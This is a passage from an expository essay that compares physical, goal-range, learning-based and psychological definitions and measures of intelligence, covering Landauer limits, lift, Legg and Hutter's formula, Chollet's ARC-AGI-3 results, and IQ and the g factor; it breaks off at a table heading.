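The result depends heavily on which energy use is included. Suppose that each minute a robot either stays still or moves to the next cell, and that each move takes 10 joules. The table compares the score based on movement energy alone with the score when the robot's electronics also use 1 joule a minute.

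| How often the robot moves | Information per minute | Bits per joule, movement only | Bits per joule, all energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 1 bit | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 1 minute in 1,000 | 0.011 bits | 1.14 | 0.011 |
| 1 minute in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 bits | 2.14 | 0.00002 |

If only the energy used for movement is counted, the robot's score rises without limit as it moves less. Staying still then adds no energy to the count, but it still carries a little information because the robot could have moved. If idle energy is also counted, the robot gets its best score, 0.24, by moving about 15% of the time.

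*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* warns about such "free control". For robots, it recommends counting all the energy used during a trial, including computing, sensing and communication, and reporting the idle part separately. It also recommends replacing a single ratio with a curve that shows the most empowerment a system can obtain on each energy budget, so that a robot can't improve its score by doing almost nothing.

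The paper compares such scores with a physical limit. *Landauer's principle* holds that erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A machine that must keep clearing its memory for reuse can therefore acquire at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule of heat. A machine supplied with blank memory can seem to exceed this limit if nobody counts the energy used to prepare that memory.

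The paper's one calculated example concerns learning, not control. It compares two language models from the Pythia family, one with 410 million parameters and one with a billion, both trained on the same text. The larger model predicts a test text better, so compressing the text with it instead of the smaller model would save 0.45 bits per token (a word or part of a word), or about 450 million bits over a billion tokens. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, so the saving is about 0.1 bits per extra joule.

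Making the test text ten times as long would raise the figure to 1 bit per joule without changing either model. The paper states that such figures depend on the benchmark, and that it aims to provide a reproducible report on efficiency, not a universal score for intelligence. If the text is held fixed, the figure can still show whether one training method uses energy more efficiently than another.

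### Work per unit of lost information

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, also divides by a physical cost, but calls the result intelligence:

χ = W ÷ I

W is the work, in joules, that a system causes in its environment beyond what would have happened if it had stayed passive. I is the information that the system processes irreversibly, meaning it cannot recover the distinctions it has erased. I is measured in *nats*, each about 1.44 bits. For example, clearing a 16-bit counter that could hold any value erases 16 × ln 2, or about 11 nats.

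The numerator includes everything that an action sets off. Someone who drops a match in a dry forest may release an enormous amount of energy after processing very little information, and so would get a very high score. To address this, Fagan's second version of the measure counts only the work that serves a stated goal. If the goal is to clear a campsite, most of the fire no longer counts. This version is closer to what people mean by intelligence, but someone has to choose the goal and decide which effects serve it.

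In one simulation, Fagan compared two devices for identifying a signal's frequency. The first was a set of oscillators, each of which synchronizes with signals close to its own frequency. The second was a digital counter that timed the signal and reset each time the signal crossed zero. Both identified every frequency correctly, but the counter lost far more information through its resets, so the oscillators' χ was about a thousand times higher.

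The experiment used accuracy as a stand-in for work instead of measuring work in joules, and it estimated the two devices' energy use by different methods. The counter's estimate came from the number of bits it cleared, while the oscillators' was low because the model gave them weak damping. The simulation therefore illustrates how a device that suits its task can avoid wasteful steps, but it is poor evidence for a thousandfold advantage in real hardware. Fagan also notes that oscillators lose some of their advantage at very high precision, where suppressing noise takes a lot of energy.

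The formula breaks down as I approaches zero. In another simulation, Fagan measured how well a network could reconstruct its past inputs while varying how much energy it dissipated. When dissipation was weak, halving it hardly changed the network's memory and so roughly doubled χ. The score was highest in the limit where the network lost no information, but χ has no finite value there. Fagan argues that a perfectly reversible system could have no lasting effect on its environment, so we shouldn't expect it to have a score. But this argument doesn't cover systems just short of the limit, whose scores can be arbitrarily high without any improvement in memory.

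A third simulation had a more sensible optimum. A network predicted the next value of a noisy signal, and Fagan varied how strongly its units affected one another. Weakly connected networks didn't retain the signal long enough, and strongly connected ones became chaotic. The best ratio of prediction to activity came at intermediate connection strengths. This simulation measured activity as the average squared change in the network's state, instead of measuring lost information, so the scores from the three simulations aren't on a common scale. Fagan claims only that each substitute measure is consistent within its own experiment.

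### Making rare outcomes likely

Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, returns to the comparison with chance, but expresses it in terms of physics. An investigator first describes what would happen without the system, then picks a set of futures that would be rare but are still *valid*, which might mean physically possible, biologically viable or, for a text, coherent. If these futures have a total probability of δ without the system and P with it, the system's *lift* is

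(P − δ) ÷ δ

A system that raises the probability of reaching the chosen set from 0.001 to 0.5 has a lift of 499, which is the ratio of the two probabilities minus one. Only valid futures count, so a random-text generator doesn't score well just because each string it produces is improbable. If a system always reaches the chosen set, log₂ (lift + 1) equals −log₂ δ, where δ is the probability of reaching the set by chance. This is Yudkowsky's formula, with the valid futures in place of the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved.

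Chattopadhyay calculates the lift of several systems and places them on one scale.

| System | Lift | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gas left alone | 0 | Nothing changes the probabilities |
| Simple feedback controller | 1 to 99 | Assumed 2- to 100-fold increase |
| Controller with 7 to 10 stages | 127 to 1,023 | Assumed doubling at each stage |
| GPT-5 writing prose | 6.25 × 10¹³ | One eighth of the human figure |
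| Expert human writing prose | 5 × 10¹⁴ | Estimated numbers of sentences |
| Maxwell's demon | About 10³¹⁴⁶ | Assumed drop in a gas's entropy |

Chattopadhyay calculates the human figure without assessing any writing, starting from an estimate that English has about 5 × 10²¹ interpretable sentences of 3 to 20 words. Chattopadhyay then supposes that 2,000 great books with 5,000 sentences each contain 10 million excellent sentences. A sentence chosen at random therefore has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of being excellent. The calculation assumes that an expert writer always produces an excellent sentence, so the lift is about 5 × 10¹⁴.

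The calculation for GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, uses a measured difference in entropy between its prose, at 0.74 bits per character, and a collection of older books, at 0.77. Over 100 characters the gap is 3 bits, which Chattopadhyay takes to mean that GPT-5 is 2³, or 8, times less likely than the expert to write an excellent sentence. But entropy measures how unpredictable a text is, not how good it is. By the same formula, a writer whose prose had an entropy of 0.80 bits per character would write excellent sentences with a probability of 8, which is impossible. The ranking of the human above GPT-5 therefore has no real support.

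Maxwell's demon is an imaginary being that sorts the molecules of a gas by speed and so creates a difference in temperature. Its lift is enormous because a gas almost never sorts itself this way by chance. The lift depends more on the number of molecules than on the demon's cleverness. With 100 molecules, it is between about 70 and 2.4 billion, depending on which speeds the demon selects. In a cubic millimetre of air, the same rule gives a lift whose exponent is in the hundreds of trillions or more.

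An ordinary refrigerator benefits in the same way, and scores far higher on this scale than any human writer. Suppose it moves 1,000 joules of heat from food at 4°C into a kitchen at 22°C. The same kind of calculation gives a chance of about 1 in 10 to the power of 7 × 10²¹ that this would happen in an unplugged refrigerator.

Chattopadhyay argues that choosing a baseline, what counts as valid and the level of detail are conditions of measurement, not defects. One could then reasonably refuse to compare the refrigerator with the writer, since one baseline concerns molecules and the other sentences. But that would also rule out the comparisons in the table, and therefore the paper's claim to a universal scale. Lift remains useful for comparing two systems against the same baseline, such as two programs that write computer code for the same automatic tests.

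The paper also presents a theorem meant to show that a high lift requires a good internal model of the world, including the system itself. Suppose a system's model identifies 10% of the rare valid futures, weighted by probability, and the system can make those at most 100 times as likely. The theorem then limits its lift to 99 × 0.1, or 9.9. But the proof assumes that the system doesn't raise the probability of any valid future that its model doesn't identify. A refrigerator has no model of its future and still makes cold food likely, so it doesn't meet the assumption. The theorem applies to systems that work by modelling, but it doesn't show that every system with a high lift works that way.

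### A thermostat and a brain

Measures that count energy use have the opposite bias from the demon's score, since they favour small, low-power devices. Deciding once a minute whether to switch on a furnace takes at most 60 bits of selection an hour. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* puts the brain's power at about 20 watts, so the brain of a person watching a thermometer uses about 72,000 joules an hour. An electronic thermostat that runs on a thousandth of a watt uses 3.6 joules. If both make the same decisions, the thermostat achieves about 20,000 times as many bits per joule.

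This is the right answer for an engineer choosing how to heat a house, but it is less convincing as a comparison of intelligence, partly because the brain's 20 watts also keep the person breathing, seeing and thinking about other things. A brain uses most of that energy whatever its owner is doing. Counting only the extra energy for watching the thermometer raises the person's score, perhaps a great deal, but leaves out the energy needed to have a brain at all, the same omission that raised the score of the robot that rarely moved.

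The energy that engineers' brains used to design the thermostat raises a similar question. Spread over millions of thermostats, that energy is tiny for each one, but for a single experimental machine it may exceed all the energy the machine ever uses. Lawrence Fogel's proposal to include research and purchase costs would therefore make a device's score depend on how many copies its maker sells.

Yudkowsky's own definition of intelligence was "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires efficiency on many different kinds of problem. The thermostat loses its advantage over the person when the task includes finding out why the furnace won't light.

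## Range of goals and the ability to learn

If intelligence is a high probability of success, a weather vane and a good thermostat seem to be more intelligent than a doctor who diagnoses rare diseases. The vane points into the wind almost every time the wind changes. If pointing within 5.6 degrees of the right direction counts as success, a vane that stopped at random would succeed 1 time in 32, so by Ashby's measure each success takes 5 bits of selection. The thermostat keeps its room near 65°F on almost every winter evening, while the doctor succeeds much less often.

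Albus's requirement that an intelligent system make decisions could exclude the weather vane, but it could also exclude many older thermostats. In these, a strip made of two metals bends as it cools and closes a switch, which is hardly more of a decision than a vane turning in the wind.

Albus accepted that a thermostat has a little intelligence and treated intelligence as a matter of degree. This avoids drawing a line between intelligent and unintelligent systems, but a thermostat should still rank near the bottom of the scale. Its success rate would place it near the top, so the ranking must depend on something else. Some researchers say that an intelligent system must reach many goals in many environments, and others say that it must learn.

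### Many goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what ten definitions of human intelligence had in common. Most of them came from psychologists. They described an individual who deals with an environment, succeeds at some goal, and cannot know everything about the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter summed this up as follows: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." (An *agent* is what Albus calls a system.) They then turned the sentence into a formula:

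Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ in a set E, and the symbols have these meanings:

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score, which Legg and Hutter call *universal intelligence*.
- π is the system, described as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, described as a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. Since the environment issues the rewards, it also contains the goal.
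- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the system can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a computer chosen in advance, the *reference machine*.

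In Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter wanted to reward systems that prefer simple explanations. Intelligence tests also reward this preference. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives the first four numbers and continues with 58.

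For example, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities far lower than real ones. In the first, pressing the left of two buttons earns a reward. In the second, pressing a different button from last time earns a reward. The third is chess. Suppose also that there are two systems, a chess program that presses buttons at random and a simple learner that records which actions have earned rewards.

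| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left button | 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Alternating buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 6 | 1/64 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The learner scores higher although it plays terrible chess. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, below a program that does little more than keep such a record, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

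A device that always presses the left button is the counterpart of the weather vane here. It earns 1 in the first environment and nothing in the others, so its total is 0.25, more than the chess program's. The ranking reverses once the list also includes an environment that rewards only the right button, which should have about the same weight as the first environment because it is a mirror image of it. The device earns nothing there and stays at 0.25, while the chess program rises to 0.33 and the learner to 0.55.

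Any single action gains as much under one goal as it loses under the opposite goal, but the learner can try both buttons and find out from the rewards which goal it has. A weather vane cannot learn that somebody now wants it to point east.

Some critics thought that the "no free lunch" theorem made universal intelligence impossible. According to the theorem, no method beats any other on average over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem weights all problems equally, while their measure gives more weight to simpler ones. This answers the critics, but it also means that a high score predicts success only in a world where simple patterns are common.

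### The reference machine

The length of a program depends on the reference machine that runs it. Switching machines can change K by at most the length of a program that translates between the two, but even a 10-bit difference can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter concede that this can alter the ranking of systems, but they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent systems as long as the reference machine is simple.

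Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proved in 2009 that one can construct a reference machine on which a single environment almost completely determines the score. For example, suppose the one-digit program "1" stands for chess, and every other program must begin with eleven zeros. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and the complexities of the two button environments rise from 2 and 3 to 13 and 14. The chess program scores 0.50 and the learner 0.05. Jan Leike and Hutter himself concluded in 2015 that the measure is subjective for this reason.

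In 2011 Hibbard proposed another construction, a numbered series of sets of environments, each set harder than the one before. A system's score is the number of the hardest set it can pass. Success on many easy tasks therefore can't outweigh success on a hard one, so the device that always presses the left button stays at the bottom of the scale. Someone still has to decide how to build the sets and what counts as a pass.

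A separate objection is that nobody can calculate K for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest would require running all the shorter ones, and some of these may run for so long that nobody can tell whether they will finish. Legg and Hutter accept this and describe their formula as a definition, not a test. They compare it with the definition of a random sequence as one with no pattern at all, which statisticians can't fully test for because they can check for many patterns but never all of them.

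A usable test can replace K with a measure devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps then has a complexity of 20, and slow programs no longer delay the calculation. José Hernández-Orallo used this measure in the *C-Test*, which resembles the letter puzzles in intelligence tests. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x interleaves two simpler series, so it has a complexity of 12 and continues with g. Legg and Hutter report that people's results on the test were "intuitively reasonable", but object that someone completing a series doesn't act on anything.

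Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe (2010) designed an interactive test to meet that objection. They use only environments in which the system's actions continue to affect its rewards, and balance the rewards so that random behaviour earns an average reward of zero. The tasks get harder when the system does well and easier when it does badly. A tester can stop the test at any time and get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs.

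Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues (2011) gave a prototype intelligence test to people and to Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm, and the two got similar scores. Hardly anyone thinks they are equally intelligent. Legg and Hutter had already suggested that people might not score very high on universal intelligence compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. The scores were probably similar because a small sample of abstract environments leaves out most of what people are good at, though the result can also be read as a surprising fact about people.

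### Charging for modifications

Legg and Hutter remark that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it. This suggests a way to measure range without listing every possible environment. A judge gives the system a series of new tasks and records how much modification it needs before it can do each one. Ashby's bits can serve as the unit, since a modification is a selection that someone else makes for the system.

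The next table uses invented figures and counts each character of text or code as 8 bits.

| System | New task | Modification | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Keeping eggs at 99.5°F | One of 64 dial settings | 6 bits |
| Thermostat | Playing chess | A million characters of code, plus new hardware | Over 8 million bits |
| Chess computer | Chess with one new rule | 10,000 characters of code | 80,000 bits |
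| Human player | Chess with one new rule | A sentence of 100 characters | 800 bits |

The penalty for modifying a system keeps it from getting credit for skill that the modification supplies. Anyone can make a thermostat "play chess" by putting a chess computer in its case, but all the skill is in the chess computer. Similarly, a computer with no software can do almost any task once somebody writes the program, so its range is enormous, but every part of that range incurs the full penalty.

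The human player receives a small penalty because a short sentence is enough to explain the new rule to someone who already knows English and chess. The penalty doesn't include the years it took to learn them. A judge must also decide how many bits of modification should cancel out one successful task, and a low penalty per bit will favour systems that engineers can easily reprogram. But a system that works out the new rule by playing a few games needs no modification, so penalising modifications favours systems that can learn.

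### Adapting with too little knowledge

Wang makes learning part of the definition of intelligence, defining it as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. The system has limited memory and processing power. New tasks can arrive at any moment, often with a deadline, and may be unlike any it has met before. It has to rely on its experience and improve as it gains more.

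A sorting program doesn't meet Wang's definition, because it has all the knowledge and time it needs. An ordinary thermostat doesn't meet it either, because experience doesn't change its behaviour. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, adds that adaptation in Wang's sense includes changing the environment to suit the system, and that it has more to do with effort than with results, so a system can make the best use of what it has and still fail. In a 2018 survey of AI researchers and engineers that Chen cites, 56% of respondents agreed with Wang's definition, more than with any of the other eight in the survey.

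Legg and Hutter reject the condition about limited resources. They argue that it is unnecessary if every real system has limited resources, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

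The two definitions differ most on AIXI, an imaginary system with unlimited computing power that Hutter described in 2000. AIXI considers every environment consistent with what it has observed, giving simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It has the highest possible universal intelligence, but it has no intelligence by Wang's definition because its resources are always sufficient.

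An engineer can test any real machine without deciding whether a system with unlimited resources would count as intelligent, since all real machines have limits. The choice of definition still affects what researchers try to build. Those who follow Legg and Hutter can start from the ideal system and look for approximations that real machines can run, whereas those who follow Wang design for limited knowledge and resources from the beginning.

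### How efficiently a system acquires skills

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills over a range of tasks. A fair comparison between systems must account for the knowledge that designers built into each one, its experience, and how much the new tasks differ from those it has already encountered.

Suppose three robots can each complete 90 of 100 deliveries on a new hospital ward.

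| Robot | Built-in knowledge | Practice runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | A complete plan of the ward | 0 |
| Mapper | A method for making maps | 20 |
| Wanderer | Almost none | 5,000 |

Counting deliveries doesn't distinguish the three. In Chollet's terms, the guide has acquired no skill, because its engineers had already solved the problem. Comparing the other two requires a common unit for built-in knowledge and practice. If the mapping method counts as 30,000 bits and each practice run as 1,000, the mapper has used 50,000 bits and the wanderer about 5 million, so the mapper is roughly 100 times as efficient. Chollet's own formula uses program lengths like those in K, so nobody can calculate it exactly either.

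Chen describes this definition as assuming unlimited data and computing power. Chollet's aim was close to the opposite, because he wanted to stop developers from achieving a high score by adding training data. Chen also objects, more convincingly, that which of two students learns more efficiently depends on the level of skill the judge requires. One may learn quickly at first and slow down after mastering 90% of a subject, while the other starts slowly but overtakes at that point.

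Chen also argues that if children learn better than adults, the definition implies that intelligence declines with age. This problem is less serious because children don't learn everything faster. Most adults, for example, would learn to keep accounts much faster than a six-year-old. Applying Chollet's definition would then require estimating how much of that advantage comes from what the adults already know.

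A score for learning also depends on what the tester counts as part of the system. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, puts an AI model into unfamiliar games without explaining the rules or the goal, then compares the number of actions it needs with the number people needed. On the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. On the adapted setup, software from the model's maker also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports best scores for that model of 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the results published on December 4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and was the first model to reach 100%, on the adapted one.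 Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%. These results support OpenAI's argument, reported by The Decoder, that a benchmark always measures a model together with the technical setup around it. The standard setup is still useful for comparing models on equal terms, as long as nobody treats the score as a property of the model alone.

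### Can instinct be intelligent?

A young spider can build a good web without having seen one. Albus, who accepted that instinct can be intelligent, would count this as intelligent behaviour. Wang would call the behaviour intelligent only to the extent that it adapts to experience. In Chollet's terms, the web shows how much knowledge the spider started with.

Legg and Hutter write that dealing with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, not intelligence. But their formula counts only rewards, so it is consistent with Albus's view. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. Legg and Hutter reply that if such a machine succeeded in a wide enough range of environments, it would be intelligent by their definition, and that they "simply do not care" how it did so.

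In practice, nobody could build the table. After 100 yes-or-no observations there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible histories, and the table would need an entry for each. A designer can shorten it with general rules, but only for regularities the designer knows about. A system that must succeed in many environments nobody described to it beforehand therefore has to learn most of what it needs.

Learning is therefore valuable because it can widen the range of goals a system achieves, which is a better reason to value it than a definition that requires it. On a ward that never changes, the guide robot is the best of the three, since it delivers medicine from its first day. If the hospital moves a wall, the guide may fail until an engineer draws a new plan, while the mapper might need another 20 runs to learn the new layout. The value of learning depends on how often such changes happen and how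 much harm the failures do in the meantime.

A system can also learn without having a wide range of goals. Some thermostats learn from experience by recording how long a house takes to warm up and switching the furnace on earlier on cold mornings, but they still only heat the house.

### A 2026 review of universal definitions

In January 2026, Chen, at the University of Tokyo, reviewed six kinds of definition of intelligence, looking for one that could be used to compare people with AI. The six define intelligence as whatever IQ tests measure, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, or predicting. Chen judged them by the four criteria that Wang had taken from Carnap.

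Chen groups the definitions by Albus, Wang, and Legg and Hutter as ones based on the relation between an agent and its environment. Chen describes such definitions as simple and among the closest to a consensus, but too broad. Requiring a wide range of environments doesn't exclude bacteria, which adapt, some viruses, which infect several species, or tardigrades, microscopic animals that survive freezing and high pressure. Chen also lists jumping spiders, which vary their hunting method with their prey, among the creatures people usually credit with little or no intelligence.

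The tardigrade is a good counterexample to counting environments alone, because it survives in many places but has very few goals. Legg and Hutter's formula also varies the goals, so a tardigrade would score poorly. The spider is less of a problem, because Albus intended a definition that would give it a small amount of intelligence for choosing a suitable method.

Chen's other main complaint is that these definitions emphasise reactions to the present environment and neglect planning. That may be true of "adaptation" in the biological sense, but it isn't true of Legg and Hutter's definition. In one of their example environments, a playground slide, resting at the bottom earns a small reward, while climbing earns nothing until the system slides down on the next turn. Over two turns, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting. A system that looks only one step ahead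 will usually stay at the bottom and get a lower score.

Chen's review concludes in favour of prediction, but defines intelligence as the ability both to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. Chen calls this the *Extended Predictive Hypothesis*. It includes benefit because a weather forecasting system predicts well, but most people wouldn't call it intelligent. Prediction alone also doesn't distinguish someone who foresees rain and takes an umbrella from someone who foresees it and gets wet. The definition covers slow predictions, such as plans, and fast ones, such as seeing that a truck is about to hit you. Chen calls the ability to benefit *gainability*, which consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good each resulting state would be.

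This excludes the weather vane and the ordinary thermostat, neither of which predicts anything. But requiring a benefit reintroduces a criterion of success, because somebody has to decide what counts as a benefit. Chen accepts that observers may disagree, for instance on whether an animal helps itself by licking a wound. The definition also has no rule for combining its parts. Chen would attribute high intelligence to someone who predicts poorly but thinks of many possible actions, and does not explain how to compare that person with someone who predicts accurately but thinks of only one.

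## How everyday and psychological notions differ

Chen tested definitions of intelligence partly by asking whether they would include things that most people don't call intelligent, such as bacteria. Psychologists have studied what people mean by the word and have developed their own technical notion, but neither the everyday meaning nor the technical one matches what Albus meant.

### What people mean by intelligence

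In a study published in 1981, the Yale psychologist Robert Sternberg and three colleagues questioned people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains. Sternberg's earlier report of the study, *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (1980), describes three experiments. In the first, people listed behaviours typical of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence. In the second, experts on intelligence and laypeople rated these behaviours, for example by how characteristic each was of an ideally intelligent person. The laypeople also rated themselves and took an IQ test. In the third, laypeople read descriptions of invented people and judged how intelligent they were.

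The researchers looked for groups of behaviours that received similar ratings. As Sternberg (1985) recalls in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, the laypeople's ratings formed three groups:

- practical problem-solving, such as reasoning logically and seeing all aspects of a problem;
- verbal ability, such as speaking clearly and conversing well;
- social competence, such as admitting mistakes and accepting others for what they are.

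The experts' ratings formed similar groups. People whose descriptions of themselves came closer to the ideal also tended to have higher IQ scores.

Sternberg took these results to support the psychologist Ulric Neisser's suggestion that people call someone intelligent to the extent that the person resembles a *prototype*, their mental picture of an intelligent person. Judging by resemblance doesn't require a goal or a criterion of success. A thermostat can reliably keep a room warm without resembling someone who converses well and admits mistakes.

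Coane, Cipollini and colleagues (2023), in *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory*, asked 402 young adults in the United States what "being intelligent" meant to them. About half mentioned knowledge, 30% described intelligence as having several parts or kinds, and 29% mentioned mastery of a subject. Only 6% mentioned creativity. Many answers included both having knowledge and using it. Psychologists call accumulated knowledge *crystallised* intelligence and distinguish it from *fluid* intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In emphasising knowledge, these respondents were closer to Albus, who counted stored information as part of intelligence, than to Laird, who thought that a system without knowledge was ignorant rather than unintelligent.

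The prototype varies between cultures. Sternberg and Kaufman, in *Human Abilities*, note that not every culture shares the Western emphasis on mental speed. Coane and colleagues cite research in which rural African communities prioritized the practical and social abilities that daily tasks require. An engineer who wanted a definition to match ordinary usage would have to choose which culture's usage to follow.

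### When people call a machine intelligent

Conversation makes people much more willing to see a machine as intelligent. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychiatrist. If a user mentioned a father, it might ask what else came to mind about him. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program privately. Modern chatbots converse far better. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) found that laypeople already attribute social intelligence to the AI systems they have encountered.

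Researchers have been more reluctant to call language models intelligent. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 people working in fields such as language technology, machine learning and neuroscience. Only 29% agreed that current language models were intelligent. Students were the most likely to agree, at about 56%, while about 77% of senior researchers disagreed. Fewer respondents called the models intelligent than called ants intelligent, and fewer still called amoebas intelligent.

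The same survey asked which criteria were relevant to intelligence and which ones the models lacked.

| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Having a body | 23% | 53% |

About 71% of the researchers surveyed denied that the models were intelligent, but only 32% thought the models lacked the ability to achieve goals. At least 39% must therefore have denied the models' intelligence for some reason other than an inability to achieve goals.

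The surveyed researchers answered between November 2024 and January 2025, about models much weaker than today's. They most often accepted tests of generalisation, such as ARC, as a measure of intelligence (37%). A model has since scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup, so the survey is better evidence of the researchers' criteria than of how they would judge a model now.

### Test scores and the general factor

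Psychologists usually study intelligence by measuring how people differ. When many people take several mental tests, those who do well on one tend to do well on the others. A *correlation* expresses this tendency as a number, where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one. In this invented example, a large group takes four tests.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Pattern puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
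| Arithmetic | 0.56 | | |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Remembering digits | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

LibreTexts' *Defining and Measuring Intelligence* explains that the psychologist Charles Spearman inferred from such correlations that all the tests measure one underlying *general factor*, or *g*. Suppose that g affects vocabulary with a weight of 0.8, arithmetic with 0.7, puzzles with 0.6 and remembering digits with 0.5. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their weights, such as 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for vocabulary and arithmetic. Four weights account for all six correlations, which would be very unlikely if the tests had nothing in common. Real scores fit less neatly, so psychologists add narrower factors for abilities such as memory and processing speed.

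The correlations are well established, but they don't prove that a single ability causes them. If two tests each draw on a random 50 of 100 unrelated small skills, they will share about 25 and have a correlation of about 0.5. Coane and colleagues also point out that many tests use knowledge and skills taught in Western schools, so good schooling can raise several scores together. LibreTexts reports that virtually all psychologists accept g, while Coane and colleagues call it hotly debated.

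Since g summarises differences between people, it would disappear if everyone had the same abilities. Test scores would then vary only by chance and the correlations between them would fall to zero, although everyone could still reason as well as before.

An IQ score also reflects differences between people. David Gamez, a computer scientist at Middlesex University, explains the calculation in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*. Testers assign an IQ of 100 to the average score in a population sample, then add or subtract 15 points for each standard deviation above or below it. Suppose the average on a test is 36 correct answers and the standard deviation is 8. Someone with 44 correct answers has an IQ of 115, higher than about 84% of the population. If a later generation averages 44 with the same standard deviation, a score of 44 gives an IQ of 100.

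An IQ of 120 doesn't mean 20% more intelligence than an IQ of 100. If testers had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, the same two people would score 633 and 500, a difference of 27%. The scale ranks people but has no zero point, so it can't measure how much intelligence someone has. By contrast, a thermostat that succeeds on 95 of 100 evenings has a success rate of 0.95 even if every other thermostat improves.

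Psychologists have reason to trust rankings from intelligence tests, because people with high scores are more likely to earn advanced degrees and enter careers such as science. Gamez notes that researchers can't check an intelligence test for octopuses in this way. He adds that it would be easy to program a machine to beat people on IQ tests, but that doing so would reveal little about what else the machine could do.

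### Binet, Wechsler and the 1994 statement

Psychologists' written definitions are often broader than their tests. Alfred Binet, who developed the first widely used intelligence test with Théodore Simon in 1905, described intelligence as judgement, "otherwise called good sense, practical sense, initiative", and adapting oneself to circumstances. David Wechsler, whose tests later became standard, defined it as a person's ability "to act purposefully, think rationally, and deal effectively with the environment". In a 1994 statement, 52 researchers called intelligence "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning quickly and from experience. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* reprints all three.

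Binet emphasises judgement and Wechsler emphasises action, while the 1994 statement describes a capability that underlies many mental operations. That capability is close to what psychologists mean by g. Binet and Wechsler both include adapting to the environment in some form. According to Sternberg and Kaufman, experts also stressed adaptation, along with learning, at a symposium in 1921 and again in 1986.

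Wechsler's wording is close to Albus's. Acting purposefully means having a goal, and people who deal effectively with their environment tend to reach their goals. Only Wechsler's "thinking rationally" has no counterpart in Albus's definition.

Psychologists measure intelligence very differently from how one would measure it under Albus's definition. In a typical intelligence test, a psychologist sits with one person in a quiet room and asks questions with known answers. The psychologist chooses the goal, keeps the surroundings as predictable as possible and compares the result with those of people of the same age. To apply Albus's definition, one would count how often the person succeeded at tasks such as finding a job or getting home in a snowstorm. Psychologists don't observe these tasks, but treat the test as evidence of an ability that people also use elsewhere.

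In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. This makes the tests correct by definition, so no one can say that a test measures intelligence badly.

### A bored child and a strong ox

| | Everyday notion | Psychological testing | Albus's definition |
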